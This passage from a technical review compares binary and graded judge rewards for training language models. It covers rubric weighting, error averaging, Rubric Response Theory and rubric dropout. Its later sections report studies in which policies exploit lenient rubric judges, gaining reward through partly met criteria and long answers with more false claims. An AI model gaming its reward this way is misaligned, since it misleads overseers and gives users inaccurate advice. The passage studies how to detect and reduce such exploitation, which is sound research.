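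Their training method may also have reduced the need for partial credit. It uses a version of PPO with a second network, the critic, that estimates the expected final reward after each search or calculation. A step that raises this estimate gets a positive advantage, even if the final answer is wrong. A binary reward can therefore produce graded feedback. Unlike GRPO, the method does not depend on differences in reward within a group of responses.

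### Why the results disagree

| Study | Who or what grades | Coarser and finer reward | Result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, weak judge | AI judge, each criterion | true/false, 0 to 10 | finer ahead in 3 of 8 | repeated runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, strong judge | AI judge, each criterion | true/false, 0 to 10 | finer ahead in 7 of 8 | repeated runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B policy | AI judge, each criterion | true/false, 0 to 10 | finer ahead in 3 of 4 | none |
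| Ali and colleagues | people, each response | two levels, five levels | toxicity −0.198 and −0.242 | across seven models |
| Qian and colleagues | fixed rule, parts of each call | all-or-nothing, partial credit | finer ahead by 1.6 to 9.5 points | none |
| Kumar and colleagues | fixed rule, each answer | exact match, shared words | 48.0 and 48.2 | three seeds |

Finer rewards do better more often than not, but the gain varies from almost nothing to more than nine points. One reason is that the coarser rewards were not equally coarse. *ToolRL* used a single all-or-nothing verdict on the entire set of calls, while Zhang and colleagues summed true/false rewards over a rubric, so the total already had many possible values. None of these experiments compares a single pass/fail verdict from an AI judge with a single rating of the whole response under GRPO, the setting where extra grades would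 reduce ties the most.

The accuracy of the extra grades matters too. A fixed rule measures overlap without error, and a strong judge may be accurate enough to be useful, but the weak judge's ratings did worse than its true/false verdicts once the order was matched. Garg and colleagues found that the coarser of two scales did better, but their result is not a counterexample because the policy itself wrote the ratings.

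All the policies were small. The largest, one of Ali and colleagues' models, had 14 billion parameters, and the rest had eight billion or fewer. Larger policies produce complete answers more often, which should reduce the benefit of partial credit, as it did for the strongest model in *ToolRL*. But training them may also require finer distinctions between responses once most responses pass.

The choice of grader could have biased the main result. Zhang and colleagues graded the policies with GPT-OSS-120B, which belongs to the same model family as the stronger training judge. If the two models share biases toward certain features, a policy trained on that judge's ratings could learn small biases that true/false verdicts would have hidden, and the grader would score it higher for them. Shared biases might then explain part of the seven wins out of eight. The tests in *ToolRL* and *Knowing When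 to Ask* avoid this problem because they check answers against known solutions.

Evidence on stability is even thinner. In the repeated runs reported by Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation was larger with ratings than with true/false verdicts in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The median standard deviation was 0.0075 with ratings and 0.0055 with verdicts. Kumar and colleagues reported a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.4 points with the graded reward and 0.2 with the binary one on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Standard deviations from so few runs are very uncertain, but neither study suggests that finer grades make the outcome more predictable. Ali and colleagues measured variation between models and did not repeat the training of any one model.

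None of the four studies tracks a trusted score alongside the training reward to see when the two diverge on each scale. Zhang and colleagues could have done this with their existing set-up by having GPT-OSS-120B grade every checkpoint of both kinds of run and continuing training until its scores fell.

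## Splitting one rating into binary criteria

A developer can get a finer reward by asking the judge several yes/no questions about a response and adding up the answers, instead of asking for finer grades. The questions might all concern overall quality and differ only in their thresholds, or each might concern a different aspect of the response.

### One rating as a series of pass marks

Any rating $y$ from 1 to $K$ is equivalent to $K-1$ yes/no answers: is it above 1, is it above 2, and so on up to $K-1$. Adding up the answers gives back the rating:

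$$y = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbb{1}(y > k)$$

A rating on a five-point scale can be split into four yes/no questions, which ask whether it is above 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 1 to the number of yes answers gives the original rating. For example, a 4 gets three yes answers, and 1 + 3 = 4. Splitting a rating after the judge has given it therefore changes nothing if the answers are weighted equally. Any benefit has to come from weighting the answers differently or asking the judge each question separately.

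Unequal weights can also set the distances between grades. Weights of 1, 5, 2 and 2 make the five grades worth 0, 1, 6, 8 and 10. These are the values that put the cautious medical policy ahead in the earlier example.

Asking the questions separately can reduce random error. In the earlier ibuprofen example, a single sampled rating has a mean of 7.4 and a variance of 0.64. Suppose nine separate calls ask whether the answer deserves more than 1, more than 2 and so on, with the same underlying probabilities. Adding 1 to the number of yes answers gives a score with the same mean but a variance of only 0.42, because the errors on different questions are now independent.

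However, nine calls could instead produce nine complete ratings, whose average has a variance of only 0.07. Repeating the rating is the better use of the calls, unless a clearly described pass mark is easier for the judge to apply than a ten-point scale.

### The weighted sum

A rubric asks about different contents. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

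$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might use the same weights, with the pitfall as a penalty:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
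| Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Warns of strain on the kidneys | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Suggests another painkiller | 0.3 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Calls the combination harmless | −0.9 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Points | | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

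The last row uses a rule from *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics. The rule divides the points by the total of the positive weights, here 3.0, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Responses B and C tie although each omits a different warning. The limit also makes D tie with E, so a dangerous claim and an empty answer would get the same reward in training.

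Rewording the penalty as an achievement ("does not call the combination harmless") with a weight of +0.9 avoids the cut-off. Every response then has 0.9 more points, and the rewards become 0.92, 0.74, 0.74, 0.08 and 0.23. Under GRPO, this produces the same advantages as a penalty without a cut-off.

A plain sum also treats the criteria as independent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that criteria often depend on one another, and that summing them anyway can give false credit and amplify the judge's mistakes. For example, a response that names the wrong side effect should not earn a point for explaining how to monitor it.

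### Averaging out the judge's errors

Adding up many verdicts could steady the reward because some of the errors cancel. Suppose a response gets $K$ verdicts with equal weights, each verdict's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors consists of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $K^2$ gives the error variance of the average:

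$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

The table shows how much of a single verdict's error variance is left:

| Correlation between errors | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 50% |

Once errors are moderately correlated, criteria beyond the first ten remove little noise. Unequal weights remove slightly less noise than equal weights, because the heavy criteria dominate the sum. With independent errors, the five weights in the ibuprofen rubric leave 22% of the variance, while equal weights would leave 20%.

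Averaging also shrinks the real differences between responses. If the correct verdicts on different criteria have correlation $\tau$, the average over $K$ criteria keeps a fraction $\tau + (1-\tau)/K$ of their variance. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so splitting helps only if it raises the ratio of real variance to error variance. With ten criteria, a $\tau$ of 0.5 and an error correlation $\rho$ of 0.3, the average keeps 55% of the real variance and 37% of the error variance, so the ratio rises by about half. Splitting gains nothing if the errors are as correlated as the correct verdicts, and it makes the reward worse if they are more correlated.

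The closest measurements of $\rho$ come from essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports how strongly a judge's errors on different traits of the same essay were correlated after a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's harshness. This correlation, called "halo", averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If $\rho$ were 0.264, ten criteria would leave 34% of the error variance. Trained people had also graded two of the essay sets. On the first, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. However, the judges graded each trait instead of giving yes/no verdicts, and some of the remaining correlation may reflect real strengths that the statistical model missed.

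Errors are also correlated between judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine models, which was worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. This is only indirect evidence about rubrics, because there one judge answers many different questions.

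Developers can try to lower $\rho$ by having the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, so that its verdict on one does not influence its verdict on another. Rao and Callison-Burch do this by default, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does it in its main runs. Separate calls cannot remove a bias that is present in every call, such as a bias toward confident prose.

Even a low rate of random error in a judge's verdicts can change how responses rank. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had a judge repeat its yes/no verdicts on the same responses. Two verdicts on the same question agreed about 95% of the time, but only 71% of response pairs with different weighted sums kept the same order. Responses to one prompt often differ on just a few criteria, so one changed verdict can reverse their order.

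### Accuracy of yes/no verdicts

Splitting might also help if judges answer yes/no questions more accurately than graded ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and between 38% and 58% on four graded criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness.

An exact match is harder when there are more labels. On the graded criteria, the judge came within one step of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.719 for naturalness and 0.642 for factual accuracy, although the two figures used different versions of kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the type of question and its subject are confounded, since factual accuracy might be easier to judge on any scale.

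### From fixed rules to a rubric for each prompt

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) were an early example of splitting. According to *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an off-the-shelf language model checked whether a response complied with specific safety policies, such as including a brief apology in a refusal. There were only about ten rules. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model learns from its own judgments, used a prompt that has the judge add up one score point by point.

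Newer systems use a rubric written for each prompt, which makes their results harder to interpret. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might include the criterion that the answer mentions the kidneys, but a judge asked only for an overall rating isn't given that information. If the policy trained with the rubric is better, the extra information may be the cause, rather than the yes/no form.

### Rubrics as Rewards

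The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues come close to separating the two. They trained the same policy with several rewards, including these four:

| Reward | What the judge sees besides the prompt and response | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | nothing | one rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference rating | a reference answer | one rating from 1 to 10 |
| Implicit aggregation | the whole rubric | one rating from 1 to 10 |
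| Explicit aggregation | a criterion from the rubric | yes or no, for the weighted sum |

Implicit aggregation achieved relative improvements over the direct rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The judge returned a single number from 1 to 10 with both methods, so the comparison shows the value of the information in the rubric, not of binary verdicts.

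Implicit and explicit aggregation use the same rubric, so comparing them does test whether the form of the verdicts matters. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle, whereas a judge that sees the whole rubric can weigh the criteria itself. A policy trained on four generic yes/no criteria, such as whether the response was concise, did worse than the policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics.

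The wording of the pitfalls may have put the explicit sum at a disadvantage. The reward gives points for meeting a pitfall criterion, which assumes that the criterion describes avoiding a mistake. One published example does, requiring that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility, but another, "Does not mention the risks", describes the mistake itself. A judge that takes the second criterion literally would mark it as met by a bad response, which would then earn points. A judge giving an overall rating can work out what the rubric's author meant.

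In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained with the direct rating scored 23.9%, and those trained with the reference rating scored 31.7%. Those trained with implicit aggregation scored 32.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics had not seen a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had. Showing the judge the reference answer therefore produced about two thirds of the best rubric's gain over the direct rating.

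Weights seemed to matter little. Removing the labels, such as "essential" and "important", raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria instead left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics make weak judges more useful:

| Judge | Direct rating | Implicit aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
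| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The paper credits the breakdown into binary criteria, but these judges also gave one rating with the rubric in view. The smallest judge benefited most and the next smallest hardly at all. The paper describes the results with rubrics as more consistent across judges, but the gap between the best and worst judge was only slightly smaller with rubrics (2.9 points) than without (3.4).

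### Checklists scored from 0 to 100

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses yes/no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?", but gives them graded scores. The judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, scored each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 sampled scores per item. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged its result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. The total was a weighted average over the items.

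They used the totals to choose the better of two responses, kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on those pairs with DPO. As a baseline, the same judge gave 25 overall scores from 0 to 100 with nearly the same prompt but no checklist. In the table, the first three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general conversation.

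| Benchmark | Before training | Overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Training on the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks, while training on the overall score made it slightly worse on all of them. Both methods used the same fine-grained scale, so binary verdicts cannot explain the difference. The programs do not fully explain it either, because the policy still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

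In one example, the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a two-question checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

The content of the questions mattered too, even when the form of the verdicts stayed the same. The best checklists came from a model that had first seen responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. When the model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, the policy's score fell from 78.6 to 76.9 on IFEval and from 75.3 to 72.8 on FollowBench, and hardly changed on InFoBench.

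Another baseline split the rating into four qualities that were the same for every prompt, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The judge rated each quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The policy trained on these averages beat the one trained on overall scores by 3.9 points on InFoBench, 1.8 on Arena-Hard and 4.9 on AlpacaEval, but scored 0.6 points lower on IFEval. Rating several qualities separately may therefore help even when they aren't tailored to the prompt, but the rating scale and the number of samples also differed.

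The title also overstates the results on general conversation. A policy trained with the reward model Skywork scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.2 for the policy trained with checklists, although the Skywork policy did worse on all three instruction-following benchmarks.

### Binary flexible feedback

In *RLBFF* ("reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback"), Wang and colleagues extracted yes/no labels from written comments. They started from a dataset in which up to three people had commented on each response. A language model turned the comments into principles and marked each principle as met, not met or partly met. For example, a remark that some code lacked comments became "includes inline comments: no".

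The researchers preferred binary labels because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and that boundary is even harder to define for a single quality such as conciseness. They discarded the 13.8% of principles that were partly met, since "partially" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. They also kept a principle only if all the annotators had raised a similar point, which reduced the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

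The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

The labels are binary but the reward is continuous. A 90% chance of "Yes" gives a reward of 2.2 and a 99% chance gives 4.6, so two responses that both meet the principle almost never tie.

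Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. They also trained a yes/no model on a single principle, helpfulness. The table shows the share of response pairs that each model ranked correctly on two benchmarks:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, from preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
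| Yes/no, many principles, but only accuracy in the test | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes/no, many principles, chosen to suit each test | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Comparing the helpfulness model with the Bradley–Terry model comes closest to isolating the effect of the binary form, and the helpfulness model leads by only 1.4 and 2.5 points. Their training data also differed, since the helpfulness model learned from single responses on which annotators agreed and the Bradley–Terry model learned from pairs. Most of the remaining gain on JudgeBench depends on choosing a suitable principle for each part of the test. When the researchers always asked about accuracy, the lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0.

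They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, using a version of the reward model that reasons before answering. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Each training example came with one principle, so the reward was a single verdict rather than a sum of several. They trained no comparison policy on graded labels, so the result doesn't show whether binary labels were better.

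### Better questions with the same verdicts

If the information in the criteria matters most, better criteria should improve a policy even when the verdicts stay binary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with the ordinary weighted sum in *Chasing the Tail* (2025). They were concerned that excellent responses often tie with great ones. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that errors near the top of the quality range do far more damage than errors near the bottom, because training concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards.

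In their method, GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, compares two strong responses and adds criteria that tell them apart. It can repeat this with the two responses that score highest under the new rubric. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen policy on each version, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger Qwen model:

| Rubric | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | Finance, win rate |
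|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and also picked the winners, so its choices could favour policies trained on its preferences. But on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, the score also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last. All the verdicts were yes or no, so the experiment shows that better criteria help, but not whether graded verdicts would help more.

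### Rubric Response Theory

Another way to get more from the same yes/no verdicts is to combine them differently. Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), takes the kind of educational-testing model that Choi and colleagues fitted to judges' grades and applies it to the criteria in a rubric. It estimates one hidden quality $z$ for each response and uses that estimate as the reward. Each criterion has its own difficulty $b_j$ and its own sharpness, or discrimination, $a_j$. The chance that a response meets the criterion is

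$$P(c_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, with a penalty on extreme values.

Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2. Both have discrimination 1, and the penalty corresponds to a standard normal distribution for $z$.

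| Easy criterion | Hard criterion | Equal-weight sum | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not met | not met | 0 | −0.52 |
| met | not met | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| not met | met | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| met | met | 1 | 1.39 |

RRT breaks the tie in favour of the response that met the hard criterion. This is sensible if missing the easy criterion was a slip, but less so if that criterion was a basic safety warning. The reward doesn't use the developer's weights, so a warning that has little to do with the rest of the rubric would get a low discrimination and have little effect on the reward, however important the developer considers it.

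A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the prompt. During training, RRT estimates the quality of the latest responses, then adjusts the network to fit the verdicts on those responses, so the estimates stay current as the policy improves.

Yazdani and colleagues compared RRT with the ordinary weighted sum on four datasets. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts. The policy trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria on average, with larger gains on the harder criteria in medicine and science. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that RRT produces better policies is weak. Both methods used the same binary verdicts, so the experiment compares ways of combining verdicts and doesn't show whether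 binary or graded verdicts work better.

RRT reduced ties only modestly. In groups of eight responses, the share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical questions and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science questions.

The reduction in judging is clearer. Checking a criterion is most informative when a response has an even chance of meeting it, and least informative when the response is almost certain to pass or fail. RRT can therefore choose the most informative criteria for each group and skip the rest. With half the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of the ordinary sum with all of them. On medicine and science, this cut judge requests by 49% and training step time by 24% to 29%.

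RRT assumes that once the hidden quality is known, the verdicts are independent. The researchers found that quality explained between 73% and 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording, which in effect measure the same thing twice.

They also deliberately corrupted verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts. For this test they used a version of RRT that fits each rubric separately, without the network. When the errors affected only 30% of the criteria, RRT stayed closer to the clean advantages than a simple count of criteria met, because it could learn that some criteria were unreliable. When the judge was too lenient with longer responses, the simple count did slightly better. A bias that raises many verdicts at once looks like higher quality, as with the confident style in Cole's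 example.

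## How policies exploit binary criteria, and what helps

A policy can raise its rubric score in three ways without writing better answers. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't. The rubric may leave out something that matters, so the policy loses no points for getting worse at it. Or the policy may miss one critical criterion and make up the points on easy ones. A more accurate judge fixes only the first problem.

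### Criteria that pass but are not met

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large dataset of machine-written criteria. For each subject, one run used the weak judge GPT-4o-mini and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel then checked the same responses against the same criteria, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score comes from the judge.

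Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge | Wrongly passes, medical | Wrongly passes, science | Wrongly fails, medical | Wrongly fails, science | Agrees, medical | Agrees, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

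These are shares of all verdicts, so a judge's three figures for one subject add up to about 100%. Youden's index instead uses the false-positive rate, which is a share of the unmet criteria, and the false-negative rate, which is a share of the met ones. If the responses met a third of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini passed about 15% of the unmet criteria and failed about 20% of the met ones, for an index of 0.64. Under the same assumption, the Qwen judge passed 56% of the unmet criteria, for an index of 0.41.

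To follow the judge's mistakes during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just started to pass. Every 25 steps, they computed an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N J}{\sum w \, N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now but failed it at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. A rate of 0 means every new pass is accepted by at least one panel member, and 1 means the panel unanimously rejects them all.

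With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using larger policies did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge. In medicine, the rate for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

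Part of the rise in the exploitation rate could occur even if the policy never learned to fool the judge. The policy writes new responses at every checkpoint, so some criteria change from fail to pass by chance. Early in training, real progress adds many correct passes. Once progress stops, chance passes make up more of the total, which raises the rate. But chance alone would not keep raising the training reward, which kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off.

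HealthBench scores also support the panel's results. The policy trained with the strong judge rose from 0.214 to 0.319 by step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450, while the one trained with the weak judge never got above 0.293. The panel is a better judge than GPT-4o-mini, but not by much. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, panel members scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

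### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge newly passed a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each error had happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

| Error | Example for the ibuprofen question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the criterion | The criterion requires warnings about blood pressure and the kidneys, and the response mentions only blood pressure | 36.0% |
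| The judge reads in something the response never states | The response says "ask a pharmacist", and the judge counts this as a warning about the two drugs | 34.6% |
| The judge accepts a loose match | The criterion requires "raises blood pressure", and the response says "can affect the heart" | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers conclude that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics, not from the weaknesses of one model. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, though, because they instructed GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each error, not its subject matter.

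The judges' most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was to pass a criterion that requires two things when the response contained only one. Their instructions already said to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so repeating the rule would probably not help. Splitting such criteria in two might help, because each verdict would then concern one claim. A middle grade for "partly met" could also record these cases. The researchers tested neither remedy.

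### A stopping signal from the policy

Checking every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy answers 300 prompts ten times each with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

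$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric, $o$ is an answer the policy writes when it can see the rubric, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative and rises towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

Those answers are hard to match. As judged by the panel, the untrained model earned 75% of the available medical points when it could see the rubric and 25% when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 38%.

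In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, which signaled a problem that the training reward never showed. Across three sizes of medical policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training reward.

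However, the gap is defined with answers that follow the rubric as the ideal, so it cannot be used to detect a bad rubric. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can also overfit to criteria that stay the same at every step. For example, opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy a "well organised" criterion on thousands of prompts, whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

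On average, this leaves each response's lead over its group unchanged except for its scale, but it adds noise. If $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $\delta_k$ is how far the response's verdict on criterion $k$ lies above the group's average, the variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2 \, \delta_k^2$$

Suppose each $\delta_k$ is 1, and one response leads its group by four points because of a single criterion worth four points, while another leads by four because of four criteria worth one point each. At a dropout rate of 50%, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is two points for the first response and one for the second. The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal for tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

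They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade them on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
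| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the twelve dropout runs did better than the run without dropout, and the other matched it. Each condition had only one run, but an overall pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8, so stopping training at the peak would have helped far more than dropout did. Dropout is most useful when a developer cannot tell when to stop.

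A rubric may also state the same requirement several times. If three criteria state it, dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three are removed 50% of the time. Block Dropout further improved the stronger judge's scores for every policy size in both subjects. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated responses lowered scores instead. In medicine, the largest policy scored 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 under ordinary training.

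Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics, so these results mainly concern the judge's errors. Dropout adds no new criteria, so the policy still loses no reward for faults the rubric doesn't mention.

### What rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

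The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Long lists with errors are the trained policy's typical fault, so the 78.4% partly reflects the priorities in the prompt. Those priorities are sensible for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller majority.

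The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something made up 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and prohibition criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose with their length.

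This kind of imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues only observed that the changes occurred together. They did not train a policy on a rubric with more prohibitions, so their study doesn't show how much of the decline better rubrics would prevent.

### Easy criteria that pay for a missed decision

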